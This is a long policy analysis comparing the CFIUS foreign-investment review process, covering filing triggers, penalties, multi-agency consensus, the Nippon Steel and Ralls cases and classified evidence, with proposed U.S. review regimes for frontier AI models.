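Suppose that Larkfield, an invented start-up in Ohio, designs image sensors for satellites. A company based in Country F wants to buy 10 percent of its shares and take a seat on its board. A citizen of Country G owns 30 percent of the voting shares in that investor. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), the companies would work through these questions:

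1. **Is the sensor design a critical technology?** Larkfield checks the lists as they stand when the companies sign a binding agreement. If the government adds the design to a list a week later, the deal does not become subject to mandatory filing. Suppose the design is already listed.
2. **Is the deal a covered transaction?** The investor will not control Larkfield, but a board seat at a company with critical technology is enough.
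3. **Would Larkfield need a licence to export the design to the investor?** For a company, the answer depends on its principal place of business. Suppose that exports to Country F do not need a licence.
4. **Would it need a licence for any of the investor's large owners?** The companies must check anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the investor's voting interest, and sometimes must count a group of foreign owners together. For an individual, nationality matters. If exports to Country G need a licence, the citizen's 30 percent stake triggers the duty to file.
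5. **Does an exception apply?** The companies must ignore most exceptions to export licensing, but three kinds count, including one for some encryption products. Some investment funds with American managers are also exempt. Suppose that Larkfield's investor fits none of these exceptions.

Larkfield and its investor must therefore file. If the citizen of Country G had owned only 20 percent and no other owner had triggered the requirement, filing would have been voluntary, although CFIUS could still have reviewed the deal.

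The test can be demanding for a small company. Larkfield has to classify its product under the export rules, even if it has never exported anything, and the investor has to disclose its own owners. But both companies can find these facts before they sign, without guessing how worried officials will be about satellites.

### Investors owned by foreign governments

A separate rule applies to government-backed investors, whether or not an export would need a licence. The companies must file if a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the investor and the investor acquires at least 25 percent of the voting interest in a business with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The rule exempts a few friendly states.

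The calculation has a twist, which the eCFR's *Substantial interest* illustrates. A foreign government owns 75 percent of Company B, which owns 51 percent of Company A, which is buying 30 percent of an American business. Multiplying the stakes would give the government 38.25 percent of Company A, below the threshold. But the rule treats a parent company as owning all of its subsidiary, so the government's share counts as 75 percent and the companies must file. If Company B owned only 49 percent and was not the parent, the ordinary multiplication would apply:

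0.49 × 0.75 = 36.75 percent

The companies would then have no duty to file under this trigger.

For an investment fund managed by a general partner, only the government's share of the general partner counts. A foreign state could therefore supply most of a fund's money without triggering this rule. With exact percentages, companies can tell whether the rule covers a deal, but they can also more easily arrange the deal to stay just outside it.

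### Thirty days' notice and the penalty for not filing

The companies must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal, and they may choose a full notice instead of a declaration. If Larkfield's investor planned to complete the deal on 18 December 2026, the companies would have to file by 18 November.

The rule requires the companies to file, but not to wait for clearance. CFIUS took about seven days on average to accept a declaration in 2025, so its 30-day assessment of the Larkfield deal might last until 24 December. Unless CFIUS suspended the deal, the companies could complete it on 18 December, but without safe harbour. If CFIUS rejected their filing or let them withdraw it, they would normally have to wait 30 days after resubmitting before completing the deal.

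Failing to file can cost far more than filing. The maximum penalty was $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A final rule in the Federal Register (2024) raised the fixed amount to $5 million, effective 26 December 2024. The change affects only deals worth less than $5 million, because the value of a larger deal already set the limit. The maximum for a $1 million stake in a start-up rose from $1 million to $5 million, while the maximum for an $80 million acquisition stayed at $80 million.

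The Treasury explained that some deals are worth too little for their value to serve as an adequate limit on penalties, and that the $250,000 figure was more than 15 years old. These are maximum amounts, and CFIUS considers the circumstances before it imposes a penalty. According to Clifford Chance, CFIUS disclosed no civil penalties for 2025.

### How declarations end

CFIUS cleared a smaller share of declarations in 2025 than in 2023 or 2024, according to figures from Kirkland & Ellis.

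| Year | Declarations | Cleared | Full notice requested | No conclusion | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 109 | 83 (76%) | 20 (18%) | 6 (6%) | 0 |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 (78%) | 17 (15%) | 7 (6%) | 1 |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 (66%) | 36 (26%) | 11 (8%) | 1 |

The 2025 results look more like those of 2022, when CFIUS cleared 58 percent of cases and asked for a full notice in 32 percent.

Companies identified 51 declarations as mandatory in 2025, up from 36 in 2024, which accounts for 15 of the 24 extra declarations. The increase may help explain the lower clearance rate, since Kirkland & Ellis advises that deals involving critical technology often warrant a full notice. But the table combines voluntary and mandatory declarations, so it doesn't show whether the mandatory ones were cleared less often.

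The 51 declarations also understate how many filings were compulsory, because companies can meet the duty to file with a full notice instead. CFIUS reviewed 166 deals involving American critical-technology companies in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Some of those filings would have been voluntary, because the company didn't need a licence to export to the investor.

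When CFIUS does not reach a conclusion on a declaration, the companies have met their duty to file and may complete the deal, but they do not get safe harbour. If an AI law allowed the same outcome, a developer could release its model without knowing whether officials would act against it later.

### Whether the scope keeps widening

Critics such as the law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang (2023) argue that national security reviews tend to expand over time. Floyd (2025) wrote in *Take the Money and Run* that the government's idea of national security has grown to include food, water, healthcare, telecommunications and AI, leaving American companies playing "a guessing game" about whether CFIUS would consider their business sensitive. He wanted the Treasury to publish annual guidance on which kinds of deals companies should file voluntarily. Kilcrease thought CFIUS was working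 well, but she too wanted government lawyers to guard against "mission creep".

In 2024 the Treasury answered a similar complaint by saying that CFIUS considers only national security risks and that the new penalties did not extend its jurisdiction. But Floyd objects to how broadly officials understand national security, which that answer doesn't address. A better reply is that the duty to file is much narrower than CFIUS's authority. When the Treasury adopted the export-licence test in 2020, it described CFIUS as "still largely voluntary", and even in 2025 companies identified only 51 declarations as mandatory, out of 347 filings of all kinds. A 25 percent threshold also leaves officials less room for interpretation in a particular case than the term "national security" does.

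The duty can still grow without any change to the CFIUS rules. When export officials add a technology to a control list, some investments in companies that make it become subject to mandatory filing. Kilcrease complained that the lists grow too slowly and urged Congress to let the government list emerging technologies for investment screening before they came under export control.

An AI law could limit this kind of growth by putting the trigger in the statute, so that only Congress could extend it. But the trigger would then go out of date faster, because AI changes much more quickly than Congress usually legislates.

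### Whether export controls cover model weights

If an export-control list included the weights of frontier models, CFIUS's test could apply to many foreign investments in the companies that develop them. The Commerce Department created an entry for such weights in January 2025, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, shortly before most companies had to comply, the Department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime.

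The entry is therefore not a reliable trigger for CFIUS filings. An announcement that officials will not enforce a rule does not repeal it, so an investor in an AI developer would have to check whether the entry was still on the list when the deal was signed. The duty to file could also arise because the developer had some other listed technology.

Export controls can also restrict a model through an order aimed at one company. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shut down its frontier models for 19 days, according to De Mooy. Such an order gives other developers no published threshold to check their models against.

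### Four ways to define a covered model

The proposals for AI rely on different facts, which a developer would learn at different times.

| Proposal | What makes a model or system covered | When a developer could know |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Training uses more than 10^26 operations | When it plans the training |
| 2024 Senate bill | Training uses more than 10^26 operations; the model is general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber; and users in the United States can access it | Mostly when it plans the training |
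| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Training costs more than $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | After the system has been on sale |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model passes a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | When the government tells it |

**Training compute.** An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A developer can estimate the total before it starts, by multiplying the speed of its computers by the time it will use them. The 2024 Senate bill separately regulates data centres that can perform 10^20 operations a second. At that theoretical maximum, a data centre would reach the threshold in less than 12 days:

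10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Computers rarely run at their maximum speed during training. At 40 percent of that speed, the data centre would take about 29 days to reach the threshold. A developer would therefore know in advance that a model trained there for three months would be covered and one trained for a week would not.

The threshold goes out of date because developers learn to do more with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model equal to one that took 10^26 operations to train would take a quarter as many two years later, and would no longer be covered. De Mooy points out that developers can also plan their training to stay below a threshold, and that fine-tuning and other training methods that use little compute can add abilities without crossing it. She accepts compute as a screening tool but not as a definition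 of risk.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, 2025) would require developers of covered systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would ban them from deploying a system if they didn't. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, so a developer that misjudged whether its system was covered and took 30 days to correct the error could owe $30 million or more. CFIUS has a maximum penalty but no minimum, so it can be lenient about an honest mistake.

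The 2024 Senate bill adds two conditions to the compute threshold. The first, that the model be general-purpose, is easy for most frontier developers to check because almost any leading chatbot meets it. The second is that the model "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this is puzzling in a law about review before release, because a developer could argue that a model it has not yet released isn't covered. Congress could fix this by including models that a developer plans to make accessible.

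The definition of a developer causes a different problem because it includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Suppose a small software company takes a large open-weight model, trains it a little further on medical records and sells it to hospitals. The company might have to run the government's test and send a notice, but it would need to know how much computing the original developer had used. If the developer never published that figure, the company might have to guess.

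The U.S. Senate bill would have the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models can do. But the old threshold would remain in force until Congress acted.

**Cost and revenue.** The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems. The bill would value the computing used in training at American cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer can estimate this cost in advance, but whether a system meets the threshold could change with the market. If cloud prices halved, the cost of the same training run could fall from $120 million to $60 million, below the threshold, even though the system would be just as capable.

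The revenue test is easy to check against a company's accounts, but it doesn't suit review before release, because a new system has no sales from the previous year. It would also exclude a start-up whose first model was exceptionally dangerous. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would not have covered the unreleased model involved, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The test suits the bill's own purpose better, since a shutdown power is most useful for systems that many people already use.

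The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 comes closest to measuring the danger itself, though only for cyber capabilities. Officials could update its threshold without Congress, so it need not go out of date as quickly as a number in a statute. They would still have to replace the tests as models improved, because a test that every new model passes can't separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

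A developer can't check its own model against a classified threshold. Asking officials whether the model is covered helps late in training, but it helps less at the start, when the model has no capabilities to measure and the answer could change as training continues. The research group IAPS noted that the order doesn't specify which factors will decide whether a model is covered or how much of the assessment will be public. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review.

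### A public screen before a closer look

De Mooy suggests making the trigger for filing public while keeping the test for danger secret. For decades, she notes, the government has published technical limits in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI law could similarly set a public compute or capability threshold, and officials could use classified tests to decide which models above it were dangerous. The threshold would not have to measure danger precisely, because it would only determine when developers had to contact the government.

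CFIUS clears most declarations without requiring a full notice. An AI developer above the public threshold could similarly send a short filing with its test results, and officials could ask for a full review if the results worried them. The law would also need to require a filing whenever a developer substantially improved a model's abilities, regardless of how much computing it used, because later training could make a model dangerous with little computing.

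The CFIUS rule on timing would help AI developers too. A developer could use the threshold in force when it starts training, just as Larkfield checks the lists as they stand when it signs its agreement. A company that had spent $100 million on a model would not then discover halfway through training that a new rule covered it. The drawback is that a developer might not have to file even if officials learned during training that similar models were dangerous. CFIUS can safely fix its test early because it can still review a covered transaction that nobody had to file. An AI law would need a similar power to review models below the threshold.

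## Whether joint decisions by many agencies take too long

CFIUS's nine voting members must agree before it can clear a deal. A law for AI models could copy that arrangement or give the decision to a single agency. CFIUS's history suggests that joint decisions do take longer, but that the lack of a deadline and a President's interest in a deal can cause longer delays.

### How members reach a decision

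The Treasury runs each review with a second agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. It usually picks the one that knows the American business best, so the Defense Department might co-lead the review of a company that makes missile parts. The White House's *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858 Concerning Foreign Investment* (2008) sets the rules for dividing the work. Any CFIUS member can examine the security risk by itself, but it must talk to the companies through the lead agency or with that agency present. The lead agency must tell the Treasury about any material step it plans to take, early enough for the other members to stop or change that step.

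CFIUS members seek consensus instead of voting. If their staff can't agree, the dispute goes up to assistant secretaries, then to deputy secretaries and finally to the heads of the departments, while the 45 days keep running. When CFIUS clears a deal, the Treasury and the lead agency must certify to Congress that no security concern remains. The heads of the two departments can delegate that signature, but to nobody below an assistant secretary. Because they must sign the certification, these officials have a good reason to ask more questions before they clear a deal.

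The 2008 order sets a different test for each kind of decision:

- **Investigation.** One member is enough. CFIUS must investigate if any member tells the Treasury that it believes the deal threatens national security and that nobody has dealt with the threat.
- **Conditions.** The agency that wants them must explain the risk in writing and list the measures it considers reasonably necessary. CFIUS has to approve them before the lead agency can negotiate.
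- **Referral.** CFIUS must send the case to the President if it recommends prohibition, wants the President to decide, or can't reach a decision.

A deadlock therefore neither clears a deal nor kills it. The President gets the case, and the 15-day limit applies.

The original rule for closing a case without an investigation was stricter. A 1988 order, reproduced in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*, required a unanimous decision. If members investigated and could not agree on a recommendation, the Treasury had to report their differing views to the President. Today a member can force an investigation by itself only if it says it believes there is a threat. Unanswered questions are not enough, although the member could still persuade the lead agency to recommend an investigation.

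### What one doubtful agency can do

Suppose a Danish company is buying an American maker of hospital software. On day 43 of the review, eight of the nine CFIUS members are ready to clear the deal. But the Energy Department has found that two power stations use the same software in their control rooms, and it believes the buyer could interfere with them. CFIUS must now investigate for up to 45 more days. This could confirm a risk that the other eight members missed, but if the stations only use the software to schedule staff holidays, the deal will have been delayed by up to six weeks with no security benefit.

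A simple calculation shows why the same rule produces both results. Suppose each agency has a 50 percent chance of spotting a real danger and a 5 percent chance of raising a groundless objection, and that the agencies judge independently.

| | One agency | Nine agencies, any of which can force an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a real danger | 50% | 0.5^9, or 0.2% |
| Investigates a harmless deal | 5% | 1 − 0.95^9, or 37% |

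These probabilities are invented, and the agencies are not really independent, because they all read the same intelligence analysis and those with little stake in a case tend to follow the ones that lead it. The true effect is therefore smaller in both directions. But any extra member can cause delay, even if it knows nothing the lead agency doesn't and so can't improve the decision.

The members' interests also matter. Heifetz and Grotto recall that the Treasury, the Commerce and State Departments and the US Trade Representative used to argue for approving deals and for an efficient process. Practitioners and officials told them that these agencies have lost influence as worry about foreign investment has grown. If the agencies that once pushed cases forward no longer do, consensus decisions move closer to what the most cautious member wants.

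Heifetz and Grotto want the Treasury to create an "Efficiency Advocate", a small unit that would remove duplicate questions and press CFIUS to finish more cases by day 45. The unit would have to follow the Treasury's position in any case, so it could shorten the questioning but not overrule an agency that still objected. They also want deputy secretaries at the lead agencies to certify in writing that any conditions are necessary. This would add a step, but it might discourage junior officials from asking for conditions mainly to protect themselves from criticism.

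The need for consensus also slows the committee's work on its own procedures. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Treasury and the other members write down a process for making timely decisions about enforcing mitigation agreements. The Treasury agreed, and by April 2025 it had drafted procedures and asked the members for initial comments, but it still needed the committee's consensus to finish them.

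### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

The best-known failure to agree involved a buyer from an allied country. On 18 December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel of Pittsburgh for $14.9 billion, including debt. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and Pennsylvania was likely to be close in the 2024 presidential election. Early that year, Donald Trump promised to block the deal. In March, before CFIUS had started its formal review, President Biden said U.S. Steel should remain American-owned.

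The first 90 days of review and investigation were due to end on 23 September 2024. On 31 August CFIUS wrote to Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel that it saw a national security risk. It feared that Nippon Steel might cut American steel production, and that U.S. Steel might be less willing to seek tariffs on imports under a Japanese owner. The companies disputed this and offered commitments, including a board with a majority of American citizens. In September CFIUS let them withdraw their notice and refile it, which began another 90 days.

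The members still disagreed when that time ran out. On 23 December CFIUS referred the case to Biden and reported that it had no consensus. According to press reports at the time, some agencies doubted that the purchase would create any security risk. Biden prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025, 11 days after the referral.

The companies sued three days later. They claimed that Biden had made his decision long before CFIUS finished its review, to win the union leaders' support, and that CFIUS had never seriously negotiated over the conditions the companies had offered. In a second lawsuit, they accused the union's president and Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival steelmaker that had also tried to buy U.S. Steel, of working together to wreck the deal. Both denied it. The White House replied that a committee of security and trade experts had found a risk, and that Biden had acted to protect the country's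 infrastructure and supply chains. This was hard to reconcile with CFIUS's failure to agree on a recommendation.

Trump, who had also opposed the deal, ordered a new CFIUS review on 7 April 2025. He gave the committee 45 days to advise him on whether the companies' proposals would deal with any risks, and asked for each agency's position and its reasons. On 13 June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which included a special share giving the US government a veto over some company decisions. The deal closed on 18 June, 18 months after the companies announced it.

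CFIUS's two 90-day cycles and the later 45-day review account for about 225 of the 548 days in those 18 months. Most of the remaining days fell before the first review or between the two presidential decisions. Joint decision-making therefore caused only part of the delay, and the election probably affected the timing of even that part.

Nine agencies spent 180 days on the case and produced no answer, which is a fair criticism of requiring consensus. Defenders can reply that the disagreement was useful, because a single agency might have adopted the view that the President had already announced, and the public might never have learned that other officials doubted it. Joint review can protect a company against one agency's mistake, but it offers little protection once the President has decided, and Biden prohibited the deal despite those doubts.

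Trump's April order suggests a faster way to consult many agencies. He asked each agency for its view by a fixed date and did not require them to agree, so the committee could not prolong the case by failing to reach consensus, and he still heard every objection.

### Team Telecom

A review by three agencies can take longer than a review by nine. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telecommunications companies, asks other parts of the government for advice when an applicant has substantial foreign ownership. For years that advice came from Team Telecom, an informal group of the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense Departments. The group had no legal deadline, and some companies waited more than a year. Companies complained that they couldn't tell how long a review would last or what stage it had reached.

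The most extreme case was that of China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned telephone company. Its American subsidiary applied in September 2011 for a licence to carry international calls. The executive branch recommended refusing the licence in July 2018, almost seven years later, and the FCC did so in May 2019. Few people would dispute the decision, but officials could have made it much sooner.

In 2016, the FCC proposed limiting Team Telecom reviews to 90 days, with one 90-day extension. President Trump set longer limits in Executive Order 13913 of 4 April 2020, which made Team Telecom a formal committee under the Attorney General. The committee now has 120 days for an initial review and, if standard conditions can't resolve its concerns, another 90 days for a secondary assessment. The total of 210 days is twice the 105 days of the basic CFIUS timetable. The FCC wrote the same periods into its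 rules later that year.

The 120 days start when the Attorney General decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions, so the questioning that delayed many cases before 2020 can still happen without counting toward the 120 days. If the applicant fails to answer a later question, the committee can extend either period or recommend that the FCC dismiss the application.

The order also lets a majority of the members decide if they try and fail to reach consensus, so a dissenting security agency can't hold up a recommendation by itself. But the Treasury, the State and Commerce Departments and the US Trade Representative only advise, so no agency with the job of promoting trade or investment has a vote.

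It is hard to tell whether Team Telecom meets its deadlines, because Executive Order 13913 doesn't require it to publish how long its cases take. CFIUS, by contrast, must report to Congress every year. Even if Team Telecom met the 120-day deadline in every case, that wouldn't show how long it spent questioning applicants before the 120 days began.

The FCC has since looked for ways to send the committee fewer cases. In August 2025, when it revised its undersea cable rules, it proposed to stop referring applications from companies that met strict security standards. An AI law could similarly skip the referral for a developer whose safeguards the government had recently examined.

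Team Telecom's early history is evidence that a small group alone doesn't make reviews quick. All three members were security agencies, so they had fewer competing interests to reconcile than CFIUS does, but nothing required them to finish their reviews.

### The lead office in the 2024 Senate bill

Under the 2024 U.S. Senate bill, a lead office in the Commerce Department would work with eight named bodies, and the President could add more. The eight come from only five departments, so their range of views is narrower than their number suggests. The list includes both the Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration, and both the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency, CISA. Two others, the export-control bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), belong to the Commerce Department, as does the lead office.

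The Under Secretary would decide whether to prohibit a model, and would consult the other bodies during a review "as the Under Secretary determines appropriate". None of those bodies would have a veto. If the NSA thought a model was too dangerous to release and the Under Secretary disagreed, the bill would give the NSA no right to demand an investigation or take the dispute to the President. The developer could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the NSA could not.

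Letting one Under Secretary decide should make individual reviews faster than those of CFIUS. Other agencies would still contribute their expertise by lending employees to the office, which would need experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. However, nobody could correct an Under Secretary who cleared a model too easily.

Delay is more likely before the first review. The Under Secretary would have one year to design the government's test in coordination with the heads of all eight bodies. They might disagree about how much biological knowledge is dangerous, or about which classified material to use. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the test is late, and developers couldn't run it until it was ready. The Treasury's trouble with its enforcement procedures suggests that joint drafting can take a long time even when everyone accepts the goal.

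### One reviewer in the House bill

The American AI Security Act would divide the work differently. MeriTalk reported that the NSA alone would review each model, under rules that the Commerce Department would write with several other agencies. The agencies would argue over the rules once, with no product waiting, and the NSA would apply them when time was short.

A single reviewer also suits the bill's rule that a developer can release its model if the government misses the deadline. If nine agencies had to agree under the same rule, one that favoured release could secure it by refusing to agree to a block until the 30 days ran out. Under CFIUS rules a deadlock goes to the President, so no member can win by stalling. To combine a consensus requirement with automatic release, Congress would also have to give somebody the power to break a deadlock before the deadline.

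The House bill's weakness is that it would give one agency such a wide range of risks to judge. The NSA's main expertise is in codes, communications and computer networks, so it is well prepared to judge whether a model can attack a power grid. But it would also have to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or radiological weapon, and much of the government's knowledge of those subjects is in the health agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories. If the NSA had to borrow their experts for each review, it would need some of the coordination that the bill appears to avoid.

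Congress could keep one decision-maker and still protect against its mistakes. It could require the NSA to send its draft findings to the Energy Department and the health agencies by day 15 of a 30-day review, and they would have a week to object in writing. The NSA would have to answer each objection but could still decide. For the worst dangers, the law could let a department head ask the President for a decision within a few days. Resolving objections would then take days instead of another 45-day stage.

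### The NSA's two roles under the executive order

Executive Order 14409 already gives the NSA a leading part, and critics object that the agency both sets the standard and applies it. The text in the Federal Register is less clear than some of them suggest. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the classified tests together. The order directs officials to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, and the order doesn't expressly assign the decision on whether a particular model has crossed it.

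Most readers think the director decides that as well. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stressed that the final determination belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, the part of NIST that already tests models for the government. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to explain the omission to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

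A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that if the NSA both helps write the tests and judges the results, no outsider can notice its errors. The NSA could miss a dangerous model, or designate a harmless one, which would delay the developer and waste the government's time. Because the tests are classified, developers also can't check whether the NSA treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to take part in a voluntary scheme.

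The proposal would have federally funded research centres test the models. These are non-profit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts and already handle classified material. A centre would report whether a model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or gave an unclear result. The NSA's director would still make the decision, but there would be a written evaluation to compare that decision against. The government uses a similar arrangement for cloud computing, where independent assessors examine a service and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

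The Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million each year after that. It concedes that an extra assessor would take more time. With only 30 days available, the centre would probably have to start work on the first day, and the NSA would have to accept most of the centre's testing instead of repeating it.

The centres depend on federal money, so a developer can't buy a favourable result, but they are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would assign the work to centres that it sponsors, so a centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was badly designed. CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory could check the NSA more independently, although officials would then have to coordinate across departments.

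The order doesn't require agencies to agree, so it avoids the delays of consensus. But it also lacks the useful part of the CFIUS rule, because an agency that the NSA consults can't force a closer look.

### How to tell whether consensus is worth the wait

The published CFIUS figures don't settle whether joint decisions take too long, but they give a rough idea of how many harmless deals may have been delayed. CFIUS opened 114 investigations in 2025. Companies withdrew 58 of those notices, and CFIUS adopted conditions in no more than 25 other cases. So about 30 or more deals went through an investigation that ended without conditions or a withdrawal. Nearly all of them must have been harmless enough to clear unchanged. CFIUS doesn't disclose how many of them it investigated because one member objected, and the law also requires investigations for other reasons, such as control by a foreign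 government.

CFIUS could find out whether waiting for every member to agree takes too long by using records it probably already has. For each deal, it could note when the lead agencies were ready to clear it, when the last member agreed, and whether the objection in between led to a condition, a prohibition or nothing. If nine objections in ten led to nothing and each delayed the companies by a month, the tenth would have to prevent serious harm to justify the other nine delays.

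A fairer test would also count the mistakes that consensus prevents. The lead agencies could record their own provisional decision on day 30, before hearing from the other members, and a few years later an auditor such as GAO could compare those decisions with the final outcomes. If the two almost always matched, and the exceptions involved trivial risks, Congress would have good reason to give AI reviews to one agency. Even two or three cases in which another member caught a serious danger would favor joint decisions, particularly for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after a mistaken clearance.

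## Whether secret reasons can support a decision to hold a release

Agencies may agree that a deal is dangerous but refuse to tell the company why. CFIUS has relied on secret evidence for decades, and in 2014 a federal appeals court decided how much of it companies are entitled to see. Officials who examine AI models need some secrecy too, since attackers could use a detailed test report as instructions. But the White House has also withheld the rules of its AI review, while CFIUS publishes its rules.

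### What CFIUS keeps secret

The companies' filings are confidential because they contain trade secrets, prices and personal details about directors. Subsection (c) of the CFIUS statute lets officials share them only in legal proceedings, with Congress, with other American or allied governments for national security purposes, or with the companies' consent. An official who leaks a filing risks a fine or prison. CFIUS doesn't normally confirm that it is reviewing a deal, but the companies may announce it.

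The threat analysis is classified to protect the intelligence behind it. Suppose an intercepted phone call suggests that a buyer's chairman takes instructions from a foreign army. CFIUS could tell the buyer that it is worried about military ties, but it would not mention the call, because the chairman would then change phones. The buyer might spend months disproving a connection that CFIUS was not worried about. If a translator had confused two men with the same name, an innocent buyer might never learn of the mistake.

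CFIUS keeps the facts of individual cases secret, but anyone can read which deals it may review, how long it has to review them, how it defines risk and how many cases it clears each year. It briefs certain members of Congress on a concluded case if they ask.

### How far a court can look

Courts cannot review the President's decision to block a deal. Congress did not give CFIUS the same protection, so a company can challenge a suspension or condition that the committee imposed. Since FIRRMA, companies can bring these challenges only in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

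If the judges need classified evidence to decide the case, the government gives it to them privately, and the company and its lawyers don't see it. The judges can check that the evidence exists and fits the decision, but they hear about it only from the government, which has little reason to look for errors such as a mistranslation.

### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, both executives of the Chinese manufacturer Sany. In March 2012 it bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, where it intended to use Sany turbines. The sites were in and around restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. Ralls completed the purchase without notifying CFIUS, as the law allowed, and filed a notice that June.

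In July CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and keep away from the sites. On 28 September President Obama ordered it to sell the four companies within 90 days and remove everything it had put on the land. Ralls had answered officials' questions and presented its case, but nobody had shown it the evidence against it. Ralls claimed that other foreign-made turbines already stood near the same airspace, and it could only guess why the government considered its own a greater risk.

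Ralls sued, and the government argued that courts could not hear the case because Congress had shielded the President's findings from review. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that judges could not second-guess the finding that the wind farms were a threat, but that the statute did not clearly stop them from reviewing whether the procedure had been fair. The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, and Ralls had owned the wind farm companies since the purchase closed. The court also rejected the argument that Ralls had given up its rights by not filing with CFIUS before the purchase.

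The court held that the government owed Ralls three things before the President took its property:

1. Notice of the official action
2. Access to the unclassified evidence behind it
3. A chance to rebut that evidence

In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled Ralls to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls had received none of these. However, the government could keep its classified evidence secret, and the President did not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive security questions.

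The ruling set an important precedent, but it came more than 21 months after Obama's order and didn't give Ralls the right to build. The case went back to a lower court, and the two sides settled in the autumn of 2015 without publishing the full terms. Ralls lost the sites, though it said that it could transfer the Oregon projects to another company and that CFIUS had no objection to its other American wind farms.

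CFIUS then changed its practice more than its regulations. It now usually sends the companies an unclassified account of its concerns and invites a reply before it recommends that the President block a deal. For example, its August 2024 letter to Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel gave the companies specific concerns to dispute.

The *Ralls* ruling doesn't settle what happens when all the important evidence is classified. In 2010, in a case about an Iranian opposition group on the US terrorist list, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never had to decide whether due process allows a decision that depends critically on undisclosed classified material. In *Fares v. Smith* (2018), the court accepted unclassified summaries in place of sensitive law-enforcement evidence against businessmen accused of laundering drug money. A summary can therefore be enough, at least when it gives the affected party sufficient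 detail to respond.

An AI developer might find it harder than Ralls did to show that it had lost property. Ralls already owned the wind farms, but if a law banned release without approval, the government could argue that the developer had never had a right to release the model. The developer would still own the model and might persuade a court that a long hold had destroyed much of its value. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing the three *Ralls* protections into the law.

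### Classified evidence in the TikTok cases

The courts faced secret evidence again in 2024 and 2025, when TikTok challenged a statute on free speech grounds. The statute, which Congress passed in April 2024, required TikTok to separate from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The case did not concern the 2020 order that followed a CFIUS review of ByteDance.

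The government defended the statute partly with classified material that it showed the judges but not TikTok's lawyers. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 without relying on that material. The Supreme Court also upheld it in January 2025, saying that its analysis rested on the public record. That record included evidence that TikTok collected a large amount of data from about 170 million Americans and that Chinese laws can force companies to help the intelligence services. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed the decision not to consider the secret evidence and warned that using it in court raises obvious constitutional concerns.

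Neither court needed the secret evidence, so the two rulings don't forbid its use. But they give the government only limited support for holding an AI release. Congress had debated the TikTok statute and voted on it in public, so the judges were reviewing a legislative judgment. A hold on one developer's model would be an official's decision about one company, as in *Ralls*, and the developer would have a better claim than TikTok did to see the evidence. Officials would therefore be safer with a case they can defend without the classified evidence.

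### What is known of the unpublished AI framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409. It would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. The framework is supposed to set the terms on which a developer gives the government access, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protection.

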